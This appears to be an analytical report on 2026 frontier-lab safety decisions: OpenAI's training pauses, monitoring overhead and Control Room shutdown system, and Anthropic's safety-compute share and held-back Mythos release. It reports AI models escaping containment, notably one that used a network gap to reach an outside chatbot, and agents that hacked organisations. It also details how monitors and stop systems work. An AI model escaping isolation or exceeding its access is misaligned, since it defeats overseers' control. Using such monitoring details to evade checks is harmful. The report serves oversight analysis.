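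OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on August 7, when internal tests of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, gave such strong results that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense, so it had probably ended by the time of the announcement.

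This pause, as worded, did not cover pretraining or models that OpenAI had no plans to release. Two other restrictions lasted longer. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, with no end date, and ran smaller training jobs and tests in the meantime to see how its models behaved. It also kept a "significant number" of Astra jobs paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Astra training and tests that already met the new security standard continued.

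OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first. If so, safety teams had priority for a scarce resource, the opposite of what the Superalignment team described in 2024. The main constraint in those weeks seems to have been the engineering work to rebuild the systems, since OpenAI did not mention a lack of chips.

By the time the two-week pause ended, OpenAI had isolated risky jobs more strictly, tested its defences with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. It had not finished moving Astra's jobs, and it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

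### What the 20% monitoring overhead applies to

The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors called activation classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which are more thorough and use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, any visible written reasoning and the full sequence of events for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

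OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the run.

OpenAI estimated that all this adds roughly 20% to "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. So the 20% is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and it applied only to certain work:

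- reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model
- from August 7, any other use of Astra with tools

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead. OpenAI must therefore spend more on compute if it can get more chips, or work more slowly if it can't.

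Suppose a set of tests consists entirely of inference and would take a cluster 60 days without monitoring. Monitoring all of it adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 days, so the tests take 72 days on the same chips. If the deadline can't move, the cluster can run only 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the tests in time, because monitoring uses 0.2 of every 1.2 units of compute.

Monitoring should slow reinforcement learning less, because only part of the job is inference. The model produces attempts at a task, which is the inference step, and the training software then adjusts the weights. If monitored inference makes up a fraction f of the original 60-day job, the job takes 60 × (1 + 0.2f) days.

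| Share of the job that is monitored inference | Length of a 60-day job | Loss of output in a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 days | 17% |
| 70% | 68.4 days | 12% |
| 40% | 64.8 days | 7% |

The shares in the table are only examples, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between jobs. The effect is smaller across a whole lab. If a lab used a quarter of its compute for monitored inference, monitoring would need extra compute equal to 5% of its total.

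Over a year, however, monitoring could slow research more than the August pause did. At the full 20%, a 70-day job takes 14 days longer, as long as the pause itself, and the next job takes longer too. The compute used for monitoring also rises automatically as OpenAI runs more powerful models, whereas its 2023 promise covered a fifth of a fixed amount of compute.

As long as OpenAI keeps the requirement, monitoring works like the safety minimum in the 100-unit example. The overhead also applies when alignment researchers train a powerful model with tools.

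How much protection the extra compute provides depends partly on whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

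In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called Astra's "lack of monitorability" alarming. The activation classifiers may help because they don't rely on what the model writes. But if a model's reasoning is hard to follow, giving investigators more chips won't fully solve the problem.

### Astra's launch and the halt to new Pro subscriptions

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had strengthened the safeguards for the release.

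OpenAI launched the model within days. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Selected organisations got access first. ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow over the next few days, along with developers using the cloud services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The restricted phase was therefore too short for OpenAI to learn much from it before the wider release.

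OpenAI had important safeguards in place before the launch. It had recognised the danger almost four weeks earlier, begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and required its strictest security for Astra's training and tests. This is roughly what the framework requires for a Critical model. But OpenAI itself decided whether the protection was sufficient, and it released Astra while still working out new rules for models this capable.

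Within about a week, OpenAI was short of capacity. It stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to preserve capacity for existing subscribers because Astra was using so much compute, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This is the clearest link between Astra and the compute shortage, and it came after the launch. There is no report that the shortage took chips from safety teams.

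Limiting Astra to selected organisations for another month would have saved chips and given OpenAI more time to watch how people used it, and OpenAI turned some customers away anyway. Opening Astra to all paying users so quickly is fairly good evidence that OpenAI put a wide launch ahead of extra caution, but poor evidence that a lack of chips forced it to.

### The second pause, September 20 to October 1

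On September 20, an internal research model was doing a training task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. The model was supposed to stay offline, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used that gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand. The procedure announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The run went about two hours past that limit, even though the monitoring, the expensive part of the new system, had worked.

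OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for only its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was much broader than the August pause, which covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release. News reports did not mention customers losing access to Astra, so the pause presumably applied to OpenAI's own research and testing.

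The September pause must also have interrupted safety work, because tests for dangerous hacking ability and many alignment experiments involve running a lab's best models with tools. A total halt is a blunt way to gain time for safety work because it also stops some of that work.

The length of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI later dated it from September 20 to October 1, but the company said it decided on the wider halt "subsequently", after stopping the first run. Condon places that decision hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on September 25. If Condon is right, the full pause lasted about six days rather than eleven.

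OpenAI said it would resume once it had checked that the gap was closed and tested its defences again by attacking them. During the pause it added two independent layers of blocking between its training systems and the internet. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new run with more alignment training, so it lost at least some of the compute it had already used.

OpenAI may also have dropped a planned release. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reported on September 29 that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. In early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with the report. It is unclear whether the scrapped model was the one that had escaped.

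While the pause was still on, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

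New models followed soon after training resumed. OpenAI published an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5. The extra network blocks were in place before all of these. OpenAI did not present Control Room, its new system for stopping runs, until November 9, though the company may have been using it earlier.

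### The rules OpenAI published in November

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company would handle a model from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarizes the rules in detail. They divide a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

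During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. If a model reaches the internet, an automatic system alerts security staff and stops the job. A system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In frontier research, the output is also cut off if Control Room goes down. Control Room acts on the machines that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program.

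OpenAI treats giving staff access to a model as a major increase in danger, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it will use for customers. For public releases, OpenAI adds more tests and a system card, plus outside testing for its most capable models.

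The rules also expanded monitoring. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The 20% estimate dates from August, before this expansion. If the overhead per unit of work is still similar, the total overhead has increased.

As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the rules depend on evidence and set no minimum testing time or share of compute for safety. This is partly sensible, because a fixed number of days can be too short for one model and needlessly long for another. But it gives wide discretion to whoever judges the evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. Under the existing framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations.

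Two days before publishing the rules, OpenAI announced a larger role for outsiders in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring on site. The assessments began more than two months after Astra's launch.

### Whether OpenAI slowed down or reacted late

OpenAI gave up much more than it needed to if it only wanted good publicity. It said that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It published no figure for that cost, but the parts outsiders can see are substantial: two weeks of reinforcement learning on the models it meant to sell, an indefinite hold on its largest run, a near-total halt for its best models that lasted at least several days, and an abandoned model. Monitoring adds a continuing cost.

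The disruption mostly affected research. OpenAI did not miss any announced launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the August pause delayed the release by two weeks or not at all. Customers got Astra less than a month after OpenAI first suspected that it was dangerous enough for the highest category.

The charge that OpenAI reacted late is easiest to judge by separating what it did before the launch from what came afterwards.

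| Safeguard | Timing | Before Astra's launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter isolation of risky research jobs | July and August | Yes, but not for all jobs |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | From August 7 | Yes |
| Two more layers of internet blocking | During the second pause | No |
| Control Room | Presented November 9 | Probably not |
| Outside assessors on site | Announced November 16 | No |
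| Published rules for all three stages | November 18 | No |

The charge is largely right about research security. OpenAI widened its monitoring after one escape and added network barriers after another. The second escape happened in systems the company had spent the summer strengthening, which suggests it resumed some training too early.

The charge is weaker for Astra itself. OpenAI increased its monitoring of the model because of test results, before any known incident involving it. Three of the later safeguards in the table mainly protect against accidents in training, so their absence in early September did not necessarily make the public version of Astra less safe. But OpenAI was still training powerful models without those safeguards, whatever it decided about the launch.

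Mowshowitz had already made a deeper criticism in July, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and for describing the episode in detail, but objected that people had come to expect misaligned models and responded only when the misalignment got in the way of a planned use. Pausing to repair a barrier doesn't fix that problem. By that standard, deciding to retrain the September model with more alignment work was a better response than adding network blocks, although OpenAI needed both.

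### Altman and Brockman on slowing down together

In August Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Greg Brockman and Pachocki confirmed OpenAI's pause on social media. Anthropic replied that it did not need to pause, because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But by late September, TechSpot notes, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Axios wrote of the two labs that "neither is stopping".

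At a staff meeting reported on September 11, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. He also backed Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier development. Mowshowitz paraphrased Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but could not solve the problem alone. Cooperation between labs carries legal risks, and the public calls for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

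OpenAI's experience weakens the argument that a lab loses its place at the frontier if it pauses alone. It paused twice without an agreement and kept releasing leading models. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI told reporters in September that it expected to "hit pause" again. Its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that stopped for half a year.

In a November 30 post quoted in Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety and alignment methods grows and as people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

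Such a limit would be stricter than anything OpenAI did in 2026, because a lab that reached it would have to wait for safety research to advance, even if it could fix its security quickly. The limit would also give the lab a strong reason to devote chips to that research. But someone would first have to decide how to measure the gap between people and machines, and who could tell a lab that it had reached the limit.

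## How much of its computing power Anthropic spends on safety

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety research. OpenAI had estimated the cost of its monitoring in August but did not say how much compute its safety researchers had.

Anthropic measured its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. It published the results days after Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Total chip-hours are verifiable because they show up in rental contracts and electricity bills, but the split between safety and everything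 else is harder to verify because someone has to decide what each job was for.

### What counts as safety research

Much of the work in an AI lab makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a coding agent not to cheat on its tests removes a form of misbehaviour and gives customers code that works. Anthropic excluded such work from its safety total and therefore considers 6% a conservative estimate, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

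Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that borderline work should count as capability research. They want a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to look better. They think mistaking safety work for capability research does little harm, whereas the opposite mistake would let a lab speed up AI progress and call it safety work.

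If the share became a target, this strict rule could distort a lab's choices. Managers who wanted to report a higher number would favour safety projects with no commercial use, even when projects that also improved the product would protect people better.

The strict rule is useful, though, for judging how a compute shortage affects safety work. The 6% it leaves is mostly research that customers won't pay for directly, which a lab short of compute would probably cut first.

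The 6% also leaves out misuse classifiers, whose compute counts as serving. This omission can be significant. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a sample disclosure as a standard for labs, in which classifiers take 4% of all compute, the same share as research that doesn't advance capabilities.

Anthropic also uses compute to monitor its own agents. In August, a system that checks agents' actions before they happen examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. The 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20%. At that rate, monitoring a quarter of a lab's research compute would take the equivalent of about 5% of the total, which could nearly double a 6% safety share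 if the lab counted it as safety research.

### The 12% figure

Anthropic published a second compute figure, 12%, and news reports disagree about what it means. According to IT之家, 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, in which AI does much of the work, went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that 12% of research compute went to AI-driven research of every kind, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety's share.

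IT之家's version is somewhat more credible, because it appeared within a day of the disclosure and describes the method in more detail. But the other reading is also plausible, because EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a lab considering such a limit would want to know the current share.

If IT之家 is right, the two figures together put a ceiling on AI-driven research. Let a be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven research uses. Safety takes 12% of that fraction, or 0.12a of all research compute, and this can't be more than the 6% that safety gets altogether:

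0.12a ≤ 0.06, so a ≤ 0.5

AI-driven research would then use at most half of Anthropic's research compute. If it used a quarter, safety would get 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest, since (0.06 − 0.03)/0.75 = 0.04. Safety's share would plausibly be lower in the rest because that would include the largest training runs, which are almost entirely capability work.

### How the share depends on the way of counting

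Anthropic also uses chips to serve customers, so safety research gets less than 6% of the company's total compute. If all research took a hypothetical 70% of that total, safety research would get 4.2% (0.06 × 0.70). If all research took half, safety research would get 3%.

The definition of safety can change the answer even more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for research. By the strict rule, 4.2 of those 70 units go to safety research, and another 7 go to mixed work. Outside research, 3 units run misuse classifiers. The lab could then report any of these shares:

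| Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict safety research (4.2 units) | All compute (100) | 4.2% |
| Strict safety research (4.2) | Research compute (70) | 6% |
| Strict safety research and classifiers (7.2) | All compute (100) | 7.2% |
| Strict safety research, classifiers and mixed work (14.2) | All compute (100) | 14.2% |
| Strict safety research and mixed work (11.2) | Research compute (70) | 16% |

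The lab does the same work in every row. Anthropic chose one of the less flattering ways to count, though comparing safety compute with all compute would have given an even lower number.

Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is a large amount in absolute terms. If safety research accounted for 4.2% of the almost $10 billion the company spent on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, it cost about $420 million, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes in 2023. That may still not be enough, because the models that safety researchers have to understand have grown too.

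### Why one week gives no trend

The figures cover a single week, so they can't show whether safety research's share of computing power is rising or falling. Anthropic's rapid growth makes even a guess risky. Suppose its research compute had grown fourfold in the year to July, roughly in line with its spending. If a safety team had kept the same number of chips, its share would have fallen from 24% to 6%. If its share had stayed at 6%, it would have four times as many chips as a year earlier.

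Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic added research chips as AI made its staff more productive. If so, its research compute may have grown faster than its total compute. If most of those chips went to capability research, safety's share could have fallen without anyone deciding to cut safety work.

The week may also have been unusual. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends, the lab uses those 40 units to serve customers for a few weeks. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, although the safety team has no more compute than before. A burst of testing before a launch could also raise the share until the model was released.

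Safety's share of compute can also fall because safety work becomes more efficient. If engineers could run the same alignment experiments with half the compute, and capability researchers used the freed chips, safety's share would drop from 6% to 3% with no loss of knowledge. If the measure included classifiers, a classifier that caught the same attacks with less compute would lower the share without making anyone less safe. A lab could raise its share by running wasteful experiments.

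The 6% figure is also not enough to tell whether a shortage of chips held safety research back. That would require knowing how often Anthropic refused compute requests from safety researchers and from capability researchers, as it would for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### Whether 6% is too little

The argument that 6% is too little starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a statement, signed by prominent critics, that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". If a company takes this danger seriously, it is fair to ask why it uses almost 16 times as much research compute on other work as on safety.

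*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a related complaint that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made in October. Calvin listed choices that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated concerns, including deals for $500 billion in compute and using huge amounts of compute internally to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before the call for pacing. The week in July also came before that call, so a figure from a later week would better show whether Anthropic has changed how it uses its chips.

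In the reply, Amodei also argued that Anthropic is much more effective at raising safety standards across the industry when it is at the frontier. If so, capability research also serves safety indirectly. This may be partly true, but it doesn't settle how much compute safety should get, since someone could use the same argument to defend a share of 1% as easily as one of 6%.

Amodei's list of costly safety measures is more helpful. It includes strong safeguards against biological misuse, which Anthropic adopted after worrying results in trials of whether its models help people make biological weapons. Any compute these safeguards use for classifiers falls outside the 6%. The figure therefore understates what Anthropic spends on protecting the public from its current models, and is a better guide to what it spends on research into unsolved problems.

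Anthropic's most direct defence is that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the overall effort, as IT之家 reports. For example, if 20% of a lab's researchers worked on safety and used 6% of its research compute, the compute figure alone would make the effort look smaller than it is.

But even if safety researchers need fewer chips on average, they might still achieve much more with additional ones. A lack of compute reportedly held back OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example. Safety's current share of compute doesn't show whether the next thousand chips would add more to safety research or to capability research, which is the relevant comparison.

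The defence that safety research needs little compute also gets weaker as AI takes over research work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although it did none of the work entirely on its own. The estimate used about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, sorted into hundreds of categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. Because an AI system graded AI's contribution, the exact percentage deserves some caution. Still, if agents increasingly do what people used to do, a safety team will need chips to expand its workforce as well as to run its experiments.

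Another possibility is that Anthropic intends to do much of its safety research later. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If so, the share of compute it uses for safety now is a poor guide to how much it will eventually use. If the number of chips stayed constant, using all research compute for safety for one month would provide almost as much safety compute as 17 months at 6%. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be shorter than a month. A pause that short would suit experiments that can run in parallel, but would be of little use for research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

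It is also uncertain how much a larger share would help. In Gan's race model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% reduces the danger much less than a coordinated slowdown does. This suggests that critics who worry mainly about the race should care more about the compute Anthropic uses for capability research than about the 6%.

### Later figures and other labs

A second figure measured the same way would be more informative than a very precise version of the first. More than five weeks after the disclosure, EconoTimes was still reporting the figure for the week in July.

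Anthropic now has several regular occasions to publish an update on its safety compute. The *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which the company plans to repeat every year, begins its assessment with the technical problems of AI safety. The foreword, by Daniela Amodei, mostly describes results, such as the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude's help. A yearly figure for safety compute would add a measure of effort. Anthropic has also filed its S-1, the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. Companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in an S-1, so a safety share published there would be more credible than one in a blog post.

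Outsiders may eventually be able to check Anthropic's figures. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and wants them to track measures such as the compute split. METR's assessment in the autumn covered how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not the compute split. To check the 6% figure, evaluators would need to look at individual jobs as well as totals, because a project's name may not show whether it was safety research or mixed work.

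According to Wheatley, Anthropic explained its methods in detail so that other frontier labs could use them. But IT之家 notes that the measures are still prototypes, and that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks. Without these, a lab that reported 16% might be doing no more safety research than one that reported 6%.

OpenAI's best-known figures don't show that it uses a larger share of its compute for safety than Anthropic does. Its 2023 promise of 20% is not a record of what it used, and its 20% estimate for monitoring is an overhead on the monitored work.

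Epoch AI's estimates of total compute at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are not enough to work out what share each lab uses for safety.

Labs have started to exchange other internal data. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how well a model predicts text before engineers train it further. Anthropic released its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that labs rarely share such data and described Anthropic's release as a response in kind. These curves don't show how much compute either lab spends on safety. But Anthropic followed OpenAI within about a month, which suggests that a lab may be more willing to publish sensitive numbers after a rival does.

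## Models that Anthropic held back in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model from the general public, and in the autumn it postponed training the next one and delayed some launches. These decisions are the best counterexamples to the idea that a compute shortage makes labs rush, but they are imperfect because a lab without spare chips gives up less than usual when it holds back an expensive model.

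### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access through Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking abilities. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders.

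Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company had dropped its general promise to pause six weeks before it chose to hold the model back.

Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it could not offer such models widely until it had safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards yet.

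Seven days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Either these safeguards were almost finished on June 2, or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had described. It told Fortune (2026) that they might block some harmless requests at first, but that it had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". (The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, but that was not the company's choice.)

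*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The public waited nine weeks from the April announcement, or fifteen weeks from February 24, when Anthropic's staff first got an early version.

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before opening the model to wide internal use, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. It later found problems in its safety processes that the review had not prevented. The restricted public release was a precaution against misuse by outsiders, so it did not address these internal risks.

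### Whether Anthropic had the chips for a wider release

The best evidence that serving capacity mattered is a draft announcement that Anthropic accidentally left public in March. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft described the model as a serious cybersecurity risk and as expensive to run. The Decoder quotes the draft as saying that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". So before the official launch, Anthropic regarded cost as a separate obstacle to general release, but its explanation in the system card mentioned only the hacking risk.

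Anthropic was short of servers at the time. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products had become less reliable because capacity could not keep up with demand. In the same weeks, heavy users were hitting their usage limits within minutes.

The White House also raised concerns about compute when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help. Officials also cited security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

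Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". Anthropic was answering a question about roughly 120 organisations, and a lab could easily serve that many without having enough compute to offer the model to all its customers. The June expansion was about twice as large as the one officials had opposed, but it supports the denial only for access by a limited number of organisations.

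### Why the two motives are hard to separate

A compute shortage changes how much caution costs a lab, as an invented example shows. A lab's cluster can produce 100 million tokens an hour with its old model. At $5 per million, the lab earns $500 an hour. The new model needs five times as much compute per token, so the cluster can produce only 20 million tokens an hour with it.

| Price of the new model per million tokens | Gain from release if the cluster was idle | Gain if the old model had sold out |
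|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400 an hour | −$100 an hour |
| $25 | $500 an hour | $0 |
| $40 | $800 an hour | $300 an hour |

At $20, a lab that has sold all its compute makes more money by withholding the model from most customers, regardless of how much it worries about hackers. At $40, withholding the model loses it some money, but much less than a lab with idle chips would lose. A narrow release also lets the lab show investors and recruits what it can build without serving everyone who wants to try the model.

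The terms of access are some evidence that Anthropic held the model back more to prevent misuse than to save chips. Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software and restricted what they could do with the model. A lab that was only short of chips could have sold a limited number of tokens to the highest bidders, for any purpose.

Knowing what changed before June would also help. If Anthropic had enough chips for a general release by early May and waited another month for the safeguards, then safety delayed the release, but if the safeguards were ready first, a lack of chips did. Internal forecasts would be more useful, particularly any made before tests showed how well the model could hack. If Anthropic was already planning a small first release then, that would suggest cost was the original reason for it.

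A cheap model with the same hacking ability would be a cleaner test, since a lab could afford to release it widely. Anthropic wrote in June that such models were "around the corner".

On present evidence, the danger of misuse was probably reason enough to restrict Mythos Preview, and the compute shortage reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by doing so. The case is therefore good evidence that a lab can delay a launch during a shortage, but weaker evidence of how much revenue a lab will give up to do so.

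### Amodei's case for slowing down

By the summer, many people inside the labs wanted a way to slow the whole field. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing so. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The following month, Dario Amodei argued for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds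 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause were premature, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have a lot to study. He thinks one or two extra years for alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

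The September plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

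The plan does not include stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

This view depends on what Amodei calls the "race to the top". A lab adopts a responsible practice, and its competitors copy it because they want the same employees, customers and press coverage. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

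If this is right, the shortage of expert staff helps safety, because labs that badly need researchers have to care about what researchers want. But this pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see. Candidates can compare labs' published safety policies more easily than the number of chips each lab gives its alignment team.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A lab has more influence over other labs when it leads, but a strong leader also speeds up the whole field.

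### What Anthropic delayed in the autumn

Anthropic had moved some staff before the first essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that some pretraining researchers had switched to safeguards and security. Product teams had stopped developing new features. Each group had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work.

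The November essay went further. It described several separate decisions:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, at least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
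| Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as a trial |

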